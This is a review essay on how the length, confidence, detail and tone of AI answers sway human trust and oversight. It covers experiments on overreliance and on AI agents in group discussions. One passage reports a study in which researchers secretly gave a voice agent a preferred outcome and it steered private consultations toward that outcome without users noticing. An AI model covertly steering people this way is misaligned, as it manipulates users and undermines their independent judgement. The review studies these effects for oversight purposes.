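Oppenheimer (2006) polled 110 Stanford undergraduates for *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, and 86.4% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. His experiments suggest that needlessly complicated language makes writers seem less intelligent.

In the first experiment, he took excerpts from six personal statements by applicants to graduate school. He made a highly complex version of each by replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives with the longest synonyms in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, and a moderately complex version by replacing only one in three. Seventy-one students each read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant and said how confident they were. On a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance), the original texts averaged 0.67, the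 moderately complex ones −0.17 and the highly complex ones −2.1.

A thesaurus can supply words that don't quite fit, so perhaps the altered essays were worse. Oppenheimer's second experiment avoided this problem by using two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. When readers knew the author was Descartes, they rated his intelligence at 6.5 out of 7 if they read the simpler translation and 5.6 if they read the more complex one. When the author was anonymous, the ratings were 4.7 and 4.0. Descartes' name raised the ratings by 1.6 to 1.8 points, roughly twice as much as the simpler wording did.

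In the third experiment, Oppenheimer replaced the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Readers of the simplified version rated its author as more intelligent than readers of the original did (4.80 against 4.26). Because thesaurus substitution did not spoil this text, it probably did not spoil the essays in the first experiment either.

The individual results are statistically weaker than Oppenheimer presents them. He states that the main effects in the first two experiments have p-values below 0.05, but the figures he gives correspond to about 0.09 and 0.06, and the third is almost exactly 0.05. Still, three experiments with different texts all found effects in the same direction, and none supports the students' strategy.

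Padded text is therefore not always easy to read. An AI system that padded its answers with ornate vocabulary would probably lose credibility. Chatbots more often pad with plain, easy sentences, and Oppenheimer's work doesn't settle how that affects credibility, because he mainly varied the difficulty of the words rather than the amount of text.

He also found that readers who saw an obvious and irrelevant cause for disfluency overcorrected for it and ended up biased in the opposite direction. Readers who attribute an AI answer's fluency to the way developers build language models might discount it in the same way, but they would only know about the cause in general, whereas his readers could see it on the page.

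### Length as a shortcut

Readers can take a message's length as a sign that it is well supported. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) cites an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo (1984) in which people who seemed to be relying on such rules of thumb agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. Petty and Cacioppo also varied the quality of the arguments and whether the topic affected the participants personally. The number of arguments made more difference to people with little at stake, and the quality made more difference to people with a lot at stake.

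According to Wood and colleagues, the quality of an argument has so little effect on someone using the shortcut because spotting a bad argument usually takes a careful look at the content, which is the effort the shortcut saves. People may skip that effort because they don't care about the topic, or because they know too little about it to judge. An overseer may care a great deal and still know too little to judge, for example if she is reviewing code in a language she rarely uses.

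A reader can reasonably find nine arguments more convincing than three if they are independent. Suppose each argument multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1.2. Starting from even odds, three arguments bring the probability to 63%, since $1.2^3 \approx 1.73$ and $1.73/2.73 \approx 0.63$. Nine bring it to 84%. But if the nine only restate the same three in different words, the probability should stay at 63%, and a reader who goes higher has treated verbosity as evidence. She can only tell whether the arguments are independent or repeated by comparing them with each other.

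*The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* gives a reason to be cautious about inferring from Petty and Cacioppo's results that a motivated overseer will notice bad arguments. (The model is their theory that people weigh arguments carefully when they have the motivation and ability, and otherwise rely on simple cues.) The paper argues that Petty and Cacioppo's experiments mixed up the strength of an argument with its valence, which is how favourable or unfavourable its content is. A well-supported argument can still describe a benefit that nobody wants. So the participants with a lot at stake may have been rejecting unattractive reasons as much as unsound ones, whereas an overseer mainly has to find false claims.

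### When a confident source turns out to be wrong

In many of these experiments, people never found out whether the source deserved their trust. When they do find out, the source's confidence can make them trust it less. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with imaginary testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. *Courtroom confidence backfires when* (2007) describes their second study, in which 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, participants found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the uncertain witness more credible.

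Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) argue that people start by assuming that a source's confidence is a valid guide to its accuracy, and override the assumption once they have evidence about how well the two match. This makes the confidence heuristic look fairly sensible. If an adviser says he is only 30% sure, he is probably wrong, and it is reasonable to take his estimate at face value when you have no other information. Correcting the assumption seems to be harder than making it. In the experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, both adults and five- and six-year-olds used confidence and accuracy to judge an informant, but only the adults discredited poorly calibrated informants.

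Sah and colleagues offered prizes for accuracy and measured how far advice moved people, as well as what they thought of the adviser. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received an estimate from an adviser and could then revise their guess. Some had an adviser who was about 95% confident on average, and others had one who was about 30% confident. Each adviser was either right or wrong five times in a row. The measure of influence was

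$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}|}{|\text{adviser's estimate} - \text{first guess}|}$$

so someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 164 scores 14/20, or 0.7.

In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of those five photographs. Confidence raised accurate advisers' credibility rating from 3.67 to 4.00 and lowered inaccurate advisers' from 2.84 to 2.23, but it made no significant difference to how far participants moved towards the advice. They moved further towards advice from accurate advisers (a weight on advice of 0.84) than from inaccurate ones (0.54).

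People still moved about halfway towards advisers who had been wrong every time. They had some excuse, because the researchers had told them the advisers had seen full-body pictures.

The second study, with 377 participants, varied how easily people could find out whether the adviser was right. Some got this feedback free after each photograph, some got none, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket, when a perfect guess earned only two. The weight of advice was as follows:

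| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference with free feedback was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. Participants who got no feedback gave confident advisers lower credibility ratings than participants with free feedback gave to confident advisers who proved accurate (3.54 against 4.41). But those without feedback followed the advice just as closely, so stated trust was again a poor guide to how much people deferred.

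People also checked confident advisers less. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. Among people who never bought feedback, the confident adviser had about twice the influence of the unsure one (0.83 against 0.42). Among those who did, confidence made no difference. Participants chose whether to buy feedback, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Feedback was also expensive and arrived only after the participant had settled on a final guess, so going without it could be sensible. Still, if overseers do the same, they will check least where overconfidence is most likely to mislead them.

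Exposing overconfidence doesn't always damage a person's standing. Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident adviser even though they had feedback. Sah and colleagues suggest that the students had no real incentive to pay attention, and that a gap of 15 points was too small for them to notice the poor calibration. In three studies by Kennedy and colleagues, group members still viewed overconfident colleagues positively after learning how good those colleagues really were. Colleagues may have other qualities that make up for overconfidence, whereas a stranger in a weight-guessing experiment can be judged only on their track record.

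Confident errors therefore seem to damage a source's credibility only when people can see the errors, attribute them to the source and remember them when they next judge it. Sah and colleagues showed that the damage depends heavily on whether people can see the errors. How easily an overseer can see them varies a lot with the work. A failing test exposes faulty code in minutes, but a misreading of a contract may be discovered years later or never.

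Participants in the experiments could easily tell who had made an error, because each estimate came from a single adviser who had stated his confidence. An overseer may have to work out who made an error in a document that an AI system drafted and two colleagues edited. If the developer has replaced the model since the last mistake, she also has to guess whether the new version has the same faults. So even if people judge AI systems as they judge human advisers, a confident error will often damage the system's credibility less than it damaged that of the witnesses and advisers in these studies.

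Memory also makes it hard to judge an adviser's accuracy. In the second study by Sah and colleagues, participants rated the adviser straight after the five photographs, while a run of errors was still fresh. Price and Stone's students had 24 trials to keep track of, and the adviser's confidence influenced their impression of how often he had been right. An overseer who relies on her general impression of a system over several months has a much harder task than either group, unless she keeps a record of its mistakes and how sure it sounded when it made them.

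## How people respond to long and fluent AI answers

Several research teams have tested how people respond to AI answers that differ in length, stated confidence, detail or tone. Longer explanations and unhedged wording both make people more inclined to believe the answer, although a reader who knows how easily a language model produces words might discount length or confidence more in an AI answer than in a colleague's. It is much less clear that longer explanations and unhedged wording lead people to accept more mistakes, because most of the experiments measured belief or credibility and not decisions.

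### Two ways to misjudge an AI answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 people could judge whether a model's answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered difficult multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. All three models are now outdated. Each participant read 40 questions, along with a model's answer and some explanation for each, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

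The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which chatbots don't normally display. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model assigned to the option it picked. For a trivia question, the researchers gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability the model assigned to "true".

They then scored both sets of numbers for calibration and for discrimination. To measure calibration, they sorted the judgements into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, with larger bins counting for more:

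$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is one of the $M$ bins and $N$ is the total number of judgements. Suppose a reader gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right and 40 answers a 50% chance. If 36 of the 60 (60%) and 20 of the 40 (50%) are right, her error is $0.6 \times 0.30 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.18$. The calibration gap is the difference between people's error and the model's.

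A reader can be perfectly calibrated and still useless as a reviewer. If half the answers are right and she rates every one of them at 50%, her calibration error is zero, but she has no idea which ones to reject. Discrimination captures this. The researchers took every possible pair of one right answer and one wrong answer, and counted how often the right one had the higher confidence:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{right}} \times N_{\text{wrong}}} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} I(C_i > C_j)$$

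$C_i$ is the confidence in right answer $i$, $C_j$ is the confidence in wrong answer $j$, and $I$ is 1 when $C_i > C_j$ and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's score and people's.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default:

| | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
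|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The discrimination gap is more worrying for oversight. The models' internal numbers could be used to separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who had only the text did little better than guessing. There was no good evidence that people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about a topic did better.

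The calibration gap mostly comes from people being too confident, and some of that may be due to how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included many questions that were hard for the models. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the ones that participants saw. A person with sensible expectations about the larger set would have looked overconfident on the smaller one. But the choice of questions can't explain why people's calibration was worst for PaLM 2, which scored about the same on the full set (51%) as on the selected questions (50%).

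### Longer explanations

In the second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models explain the same answers in nine ways, combining three levels of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones. The shortest versions had about nine words and gave no reason, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

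People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was long than when it was short, and more confident with a short explanation than with none. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, and anything above 10 counts as strong evidence. The factor was 25 for long explanations against short ones and more than 100 for short explanations against none. These figures don't measure how much confidence rose, because a small but consistent difference can produce a high Bayes factor.

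In this experiment, the extra confidence was unearned. The models had already chosen their answers before the researchers set the length, so a long explanation was no more likely to accompany a right answer than a short one was. Nor did the additional reasons help people to work out which answers were right. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor moderately favoured there being no difference. (Both scores are low partly because the researchers attached "sure" and "not sure" to answers without regard to whether they were right, which made everyone's task harder and could have hidden a small benefit from the reasons.)

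If length raises confidence in right and wrong answers alike, the damage depends mainly on how accurate the system is. A reviewer might approve every answer in which her confidence exceeds a certain level, and longer explanations might raise another 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones above it. If the system is right 80 times in 100, she would approve 8 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones out of every 100. If it is right half the time, like two of the models in this experiment, she would approve 5 more of each.

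The long explanations contained more reasoning as well as more words, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of verbosity. Participants couldn't have known that the researchers had told the model to justify an answer whether or not it was right, so they could reasonably treat the extra reasons as evidence for the answer. The versions sometimes differed in other ways, too. In one physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, the short "not sure" explanation ended by naming a different option as the correct one, so a reader who lost confidence at that point was responding to the content.

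On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to pick an answer themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. This was probably wise, because when they chose a different answer they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The finding about length is about participants' confidence, not their choices, so it doesn't directly show that long explanations make people defer more to the model.

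Even the longest explanations were short for a chatbot. A reader can take in 115 words in half a minute, but she may skim a plan or report of several pages, give up on it, or feel that it is thorough. The experiment can't show which of these would happen.

### Hedged, plain and emphatic wording

Stated confidence had a clearer effect than length. Steyvers and colleagues found that people in all three groups trusted "sure" more than "somewhat sure" and "somewhat sure" more than "not sure", with Bayes factors above 100 each time. People can therefore read verbal signs of uncertainty in AI text, which would help them if the wording matched the model's real confidence.

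Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested how 304 people reacted to AI responses that were hedged ("might", "it is not clear"), plain, or emphatic ("undoubtedly", "I can confidently say"). Each participant rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions from a Reddit forum on a slider from 0 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100, and couldn't leave the slider at 50. They then read an AI response and could move the slider. The researchers had a language model rewrite the plain response to make the hedged and emphatic versions, so the claims stayed largely the same.

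They measured two kinds of change. A belief switch means that the participant crossed the midpoint, for example from "probably false" to "probably true". A belief shift measures how far she moved towards the AI's position:

$$\text{belief shift} = a \times (x_{\text{after}} - x_{\text{before}})$$

where $x$ is the slider position minus 50, and $a$ is 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. Someone who starts at 30, reads that the claim is true and moves to 45 has a belief shift of 15 but no switch. If she moves to 65 instead, her shift is 35 and she has switched.

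On average, people shifted 10.6 points towards hedged responses, 15.6 towards plain ones and 13.2 towards emphatic ones. Compared with hedged wording, plain wording also roughly doubled the odds of a switch, while emphatic wording did not significantly raise them. Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may put people off. This is plausible, but they compared plain and emphatic wording only with hedged wording, so the advantage of plain over emphatic wording could be due to chance.

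This is compatible with the finding that "sure" beats "somewhat sure", because "somewhat sure" is a hedge, whereas the plain responses stated the facts without one. A reasonable reading of both studies is that hedges make people believe an answer less, and that adding "undoubtedly" to a flat statement has little further effect. If so, a chatbot can benefit from confident wording without sounding boastful. Wu and colleagues noticed that the model they used left out words such as "might" and "possibly" by default, so its ordinary prose already had most of the advantage.

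They also found that people with weak initial beliefs changed their views more, and that the wording made much more difference to them. An overseer who has worked out her own view before reading the AI's answer may therefore be fairly hard to sway by style, while one who reads the answer to form a view is easier to sway.

The experiment can't measure overreliance, though, because the AI was right about every factual claim. Participants' accuracy on those claims rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read its responses, so anything that made the AI more persuasive also tended to make people more accurate. Participants were too resistant, as a fifth of their final judgements went against the AI, although the researchers hadn't told them it was always right. Some of this resistance was accidental, since participants misread which side the AI was on in about 10% of all trials.

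### Detail, clarity and the quality of the answer

Wu and colleagues varied the amount of detail as well. A low-detail response had one fact, one source and at most one statistic, and a high-detail response had at least two of each. High detail multiplied the odds of a switch by about 2.4 and increased the belief shift by 3.7 points. (Strictly, these estimates apply to hedged responses, but the researchers found no significant sign that the effect of detail depended on the wording.)

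Readers should respond to evidence, so this result doesn't count against them. But they had to rely on the evidence without checking it, because the researchers told them not to consult anything else. The lawyers who filed a brief with invented citations also relied on the sources in an AI answer without checking them, though they could have looked them up. Detail should persuade readers only if the sources exist and support the claim, which readers can't learn from the text alone.

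A small study suggests that detail and clarity can even make up for lower quality. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), 21 crowd workers compared pairs of answers from a system that writes responses from documents it looks up. The better answer in each pair drew on relevant passages that covered the question well. The poorer one covered a single aspect of the topic, or came from the model's memory without any documents. The workers said they trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons.

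The workers did not prefer the poorer answer in all of the other 216 cases, because they could also say that they trusted both answers equally. The poorer answers weren't necessarily false, and nothing on the screen showed where each answer came from. When the researchers added accurate notes, for instance that an answer had no traceable origin, the workers chose the better answer 165 times. The notes came close to identifying the worse answer, so the number is perhaps surprisingly low.

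The evidence about clarity comes from the workers' comments. Some preferred a poorer answer because it was clearer or gave practical advice with named resources, and specific examples often increased their trust whether or not the examples were accurate. Others found extra breadth distracting when it didn't address the question. Łajewska and Balog did not deliberately vary clarity or detail, and people can be wrong about why they trusted something. Six of the workers completed every task, supplying 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the results may reflect the tastes of a few people.

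### Friendly and polite chatbots

Conversational tone seems to make false information more believable. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an online experiment by Liao and Sundar in which 477 people thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent the chatbot one question from a list, and it replied with incorrect information in either a more or a less conversational style. People who got the more conversational replies were more likely to find the information credible, even when the claims were absurd, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy.

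Liao and Sundar explain the result with what they call the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines lack human intuition and can't make subjective judgements. A conversational reply seems to weaken this belief. If they are right, people start out skeptical of what a machine tells them, but an ordinary design choice can remove much of that skepticism. Sundar adds that a conversational answer feels tailored because it responds specifically to the user's question.

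McVerry reports the direction of the effect but not its size. Participants rated the advice's credibility but did not have to act on it, and someone may find a claim about ginger fairly credible without wanting to give up chemotherapy. Because every reply was false, the experiment also can't show whether a conversational tone makes people worse at telling true from false or more trusting of everything. The experiment on clarifying questions suggests they become more trusting, since those questions raised people's confidence in both correct and flawed responses. Conversational phrases also add words, so the friendlier replies may have been longer.

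Politeness appears to work the other way. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave participants a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to its false answers. This may be because polite speakers tend to soften their claims, so a polite chatbot may sound less certain than a blunt one. Politeness may also encourage users to rely on their own judgement by signalling deference to them. "Friendly" covers several kinds of language that may have opposite effects, so making a chatbot colder won't necessarily reduce overreliance.

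### Deference to short, wrong answers

The most dramatic results come from Marcoccia and colleagues, whose experiments with wrong AI advice did not vary its style. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People rarely write about such details online, so a language model tends to make up an answer. The advice came from the model Step 3.5 Flash.

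In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask for its advice. The figures were 44% and 3% in a replication with wrong answers prepared in advance. Later experiments included paid groups, in which participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The third of these later experiments showed advice automatically, and whether people had asked for it made little difference.

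The results of the experiment that reminded people of the payment before every question illustrate the pattern well. The share of wrong answers here is the remainder after subtracting the other two shares.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| AI available, no payment | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| AI available, payment | 16% | 76% | 8% |

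Without payment, access to AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. About 30 of those points came from people declining to answer less often and about 17 from fewer right answers, so the AI led some people to give up answers they would otherwise have got right. With payment, the average person would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI, compared with about 3 cents without it.

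Only one experiment measured confidence. When no money was at stake, people's average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. When money was at stake, the averages were 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. In the experiment shown in the table, people with money at stake asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for people with no money at stake.

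Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI's advice can't be sensible delegation because the advice was wrong, but the participants didn't know it was wrong. The researchers found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered most of the questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one. Participants never saw the model's name, so someone used to better models had good reason to expect useful advice. The experiments show that people will follow an AI system into error on a large scale, but a reasonable person with mistaken expectations might do the same. The experiments compared AI advice with no advice, so it is also unclear whether participants would have followed a human adviser any less.

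The researchers offer three possible mechanisms. People may trust AI, having an answer available may make it feel easier to commit to one, or fluent text may suppress the doubt that would normally make someone pause. Only the last would count as unearned authority as defined here, and the experiments can't separate it from the others.

The method counts against verbosity as the cause, because the researchers had instructed the model to answer briefly and reused those answers in the later experiments. People gave up their own judgement without long explanations to persuade them. The answers may still have been fluent and confident, so this doesn't rule out style in general. But it suggests that when people know little about a question and an answer is available, even a short answer may produce most of the deference.

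### Which experiments separate style from content

The experiments differ most in how well they isolate the writing and in whether they recorded what people did.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Length and stated confidence | Estimated chance that the answer was right | Longer versions gave more reasons |
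| Wu and colleagues, wording | Hedged, plain or emphatic | Change in belief | Little |
| Wu and colleagues, detail | Number of facts, sources and statistics | Change in belief | The evidence itself |
| Łajewska and Balog | Quality of the answer, notes about it | Which answer people trusted more | Clarity and detail |
| Liao and Sundar, in McVerry | Conversational tone | Credibility | Possibly length |
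| Marcoccia and colleagues | Access to wrong advice | Answers, refusals and confidence | Style did not vary |

Wu and colleagues came closest to changing only the style, by rewriting the same response with different degrees of confidence, but their factual responses contained no errors for people to accept. Pak and colleagues combined a change of tone with false answers, and found that the more courteous version misled people less. Marcoccia and colleagues have the best evidence about behaviour, because participants gave answers, some with money at stake.

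Emphatic wording did not significantly increase switching. Longer explanations made people more confident but did not improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which supports the concern about verbosity.

So people don't fully discount length and confidence when a machine produced the text, and to that extent they respond to AI systems as they do to human advisers. But most participants were members of the public reading isolated answers on topics they knew little about, and in two of the experiments the researchers told them not to look anything up. An overseer often knows the subject, can run a test or open a source, and will see the same system's work again. If she has time to use these advantages, they could considerably reduce the effect of style.

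Fluency is the feature these experiments isolate least well. Even the curt versions were grammatical and easy to read, so comparing a long answer with a short one usually means comparing two fluent texts. Separating fluency from length and confidence requires smooth and awkward versions of the same true and false claims, and readers who know enough to recognise the false ones.

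## What happens when an AI system joins a group discussion

Some researchers have added an AI system to a group discussion, where other people are also trying to speak. This comes closer than the experiments on isolated answers to the conditions in which talkative people become leaders. The system might produce most of the talk, shape the wording that the group settles on, decide the outcome, or get the other members to see it as their leader. One kind of influence doesn't guarantee the others, since someone who takes the minutes can shape a group's wording without leading it. There is good evidence that AI systems can produce most of the talk and shape the wording, but very little that they decide outcomes by talking more or that people regard them as leaders.

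### Holding the floor

In *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025) gave 179 undergraduates a survival exercise. Teams imagined a crash on the Moon or in a frozen wilderness and ranked 15 salvaged items, such as matches and a compass, by importance. Thirty-seven teams had three students, and another 37 had two students and an agent running on GPT-4, which is now outdated. Everyone had a random nickname and typed into a shared chat for 20 minutes.

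The agent did not send significantly more messages than the students, but it wrote much longer ones, although the researchers had told it to keep its replies short. Their table gives an average of 7.96 words per message for the agent and 30.57 for its human teammates, but these numbers must have been switched. The researchers write that the agent's messages were longer, and they found no significant difference in message length between its teammates and the students in all-human teams, who averaged 9.32 words. With the numbers switched back, the agent wrote roughly 700 words per session and each teammate about 140, so the agent supplied about 70% of its team's text.

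Much of that text was repetitive. Software that compares the meaning of successive messages scored the agent lower than its teammates for new information (0.45 against 0.58) and far lower for conciseness (0.04 against 0.35). The agent scored higher on a word-count measure of language associated with leadership and status (76 against 47), and it used "we", "us" and "our" more than twice as often. The researchers had told it to build knowledge with its teammates, which may explain its use of these pronouns.

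The agent scored 0.10 for "social impact", the tendency to draw responses from other members, compared with 0.09 for its teammates and 0.08 for students in all-human teams. These differences could easily be due to chance. If saying more were enough to win influence, the agent should have drawn far more responses than anyone else, so the result is modest evidence against extending the babble hypothesis to AI. However, the measure doesn't show whether the people who responded also agreed.

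The transcripts are less reassuring. The agent proposed strategies, set priorities and repeatedly asked for agreement, and students often replied with brief approval. Once students worked out which member was the AI, often from its flat tone and long messages, they increasingly treated it as a "secretary", asking it to put the list in order or remind them what was left. They also asked it to confirm whether an item was important, and Choi and colleagues, who use the term "secretary", concluded from these requests for confirmation that students reasoned less and deferred more.

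In a follow-up, *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers also asked students how they felt. Graffius (2026) describes the design in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*. Sixteen teams of two students and an AI, and 17 teams of three students, spent 18 minutes discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive Google model, limited to 50 tokens per message (a little under 40 words). Despite this limit, it talked the most and again added the least new information.

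Students in the mixed teams responded less to one another and reported less belonging and lower status. The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued they felt. Graffius points out that the researchers observed this dominance and did not manipulate it, so it may not have made students feel less valued. Perhaps the AI wrote more because the students in teams that were already going badly said little. The mixed teams also had only two humans, which changes how people take part whatever the third member does. But another randomised experiment, *Coordinating Minds*, also found that students in all-human teams reported learning more from one another and considering ideas more inclusively than those with an AI teammate.

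Newer models may behave differently. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to help choose a safe field station. It named the station it was leaning towards but held off deciding and asked the others what they knew. A teammate then mentioned a radio alert about a dam upstream, and the model ruled that station out. This is a single example, but a model that asks what others know before arguing for an answer would presumably add more to a discussion than GPT-4 did.

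### Shaping the wording

A member can influence how a group talks without talking more than the others. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, kept the amount of talk nearly equal by allowing each member one sentence at a time. Groups of 24 described the same abstract figure, made of geometric pieces, over 40 rounds. In each round, the software paired members at random, and each wrote a description before seeing the partner's. People earned more money when the two descriptions were similar. The share of members that were AI agents, running on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, ranged from zero to three-quarters across groups. The people knew that some partners might be AI.

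When a third of the members were agents, their contribution to the group's final vocabulary was 60.7%. This doesn't mean that they wrote 60.7% of the words, because the score adjusts for the number of agents and people. For each word that the group ended up using consistently, the score is

$$s = \frac{u_A/p_A}{u_A/p_A + u_H/p_H}$$

where $u_A$ and $u_H$ are the numbers of times that agents and humans used the word in the first three rounds after it appeared, and $p_A$ and $p_H$ are their shares of the group. Suppose 8 agents use a new word 15 times and 16 people use it 20 times. The score is $45/(45+30)$, or 60%, although the agents account for only 15 of the 35 uses (43%). If agents and people contributed equally per head, the score would be 50%. So 60.7% means that an agent contributed about one and a half times as much as a person, which is a real advantage but a smaller one than the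 number suggests.

The agents had less influence over the underlying ideas. Chen and colleagues clustered descriptions with similar meanings and scored each cluster the same way. When a third of the members were agents, this conceptual score was about 0.6 times the word score, which implies roughly 36%, below an equal contribution. When three-quarters were agents, the conceptual score reached 100%. The group with the fewest agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", and the group with the most agents settled on words such as "triangle" and "square".

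The agents had two advantages that had nothing to do with verbosity. Because they all ran on the same model, they began with similar descriptions, and they also changed their wording less than people did in response to their partners. When the researchers told the agents to stick to their own wording, the ratio of the conceptual score to the word score rose from 0.599 to 1.304, but the group's agreement on a description fell by 9.6%. Telling the agents to copy their partners lowered the ratio to 0.342. Persistence therefore seems to have increased the agents' conceptual influence at the expense of agreement. (The ratio also rises if the agents contribute fewer of the words, so it isn't a clean measure of influence over ideas.)

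When people looked back at nine of their rounds, they were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, by about 0.46 points on a five-point scale. Some may have called a description AI-written because they disliked it. The length of the description had no significant effect, but the descriptions were single sentences, so their length couldn't vary much. In the group with the most agents, this reluctance reversed, but that group had only six people. Chen and colleagues say that people resist at first and gradually yield, but this evidence compares different groups rather than following the same people over time.

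Each proportion of agents was tried in only one group, so a peculiarity of that group could look like an effect of the agents. The participants came from Chinese universities and wrote in English, which may have given them another reason to borrow an AI's phrasing. No description was right or wrong, so adopting one could not be a mistake.

Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, found that an AI influenced people's wording while talking even less. Twenty teams of three or four people worked on a puzzle for 40 minutes while a voice assistant played recorded messages at fixed intervals. Teams adopted the assistant's names for parts of the puzzle and talked more about whatever it had just mentioned. When its hints were unhelpful, they resisted its names for the central parts but still adopted those for peripheral ones. This happened even though most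 participants did not consider the assistant part of the team. Riedl and colleagues concede that a written instruction sheet would probably have a similar effect, so the result may show only that people reuse words they have recently heard.

### Where the AI appears on the screen

An AI's influence may also depend on how prominent the interface makes it. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 18 pairs of people who already knew each other held three video discussions with Lisa, a voice agent running on GPT-4o. The researchers secretly gave Lisa a preferred outcome to promote, such as putting cultural spaces first in a school on Mars. Each discussion used a different layout:

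- At the round table, Lisa appeared the same size as the humans and could speak whenever there was a lull.
- At the edge of the screen, she was smaller and could only raise a hand until somebody invited her in.
- In the breakout layout, she was absent from the discussion, and each person could consult her in a private room.

At the table, people disagreed with Lisa openly and questioned her suggestions together. But they also let her speak out of politeness and asked her for a sanity check even when they already agreed with each other, which gave her more chances to promote her preference. Some held back from criticising her because their partner was watching. One participant said, "You're afraid of the judgment of other humans".

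When Lisa began at the edge, most pairs invited her into the discussion early and kept her in it, so it came to resemble the round table. Participants who the researchers had assigned strong preferences reported watching for errors more in this layout than in the breakout layout.

In the private rooms, people could choose which of Lisa's points to bring back, but they rarely argued with her, and her influence went unnoticed. One participant asked whether cooking together could create kinship. Lisa praised the idea and then suggested tracing where each ingredient came from, which served her assigned preference. Another pair had agreed on cultural experiences before consulting her and came back talking about trade. Someone who uses a chatbot alone is in much the same position, with nobody else present to notice that the chatbot has changed the subject.

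Participants' ratings of how much Lisa influenced the final decision did not differ significantly between layouts. This is weak evidence that prominence made no difference, because ratings can't capture influence that people fail to notice. The layouts changed both how visible Lisa was and how much control people had over her, so the study can't separate the two effects.

### Deciding the outcome and being seen as leader

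| Study | Holding the floor | Shaping the wording | Deciding the outcome | Being seen as leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Yes | No extra "social impact" | Not measured | Not asked, but students treated it as a secretary |
| Nixon and colleagues, in Graffius | Yes | Not measured | No strong measure of decision quality | Students felt they had less status themselves |
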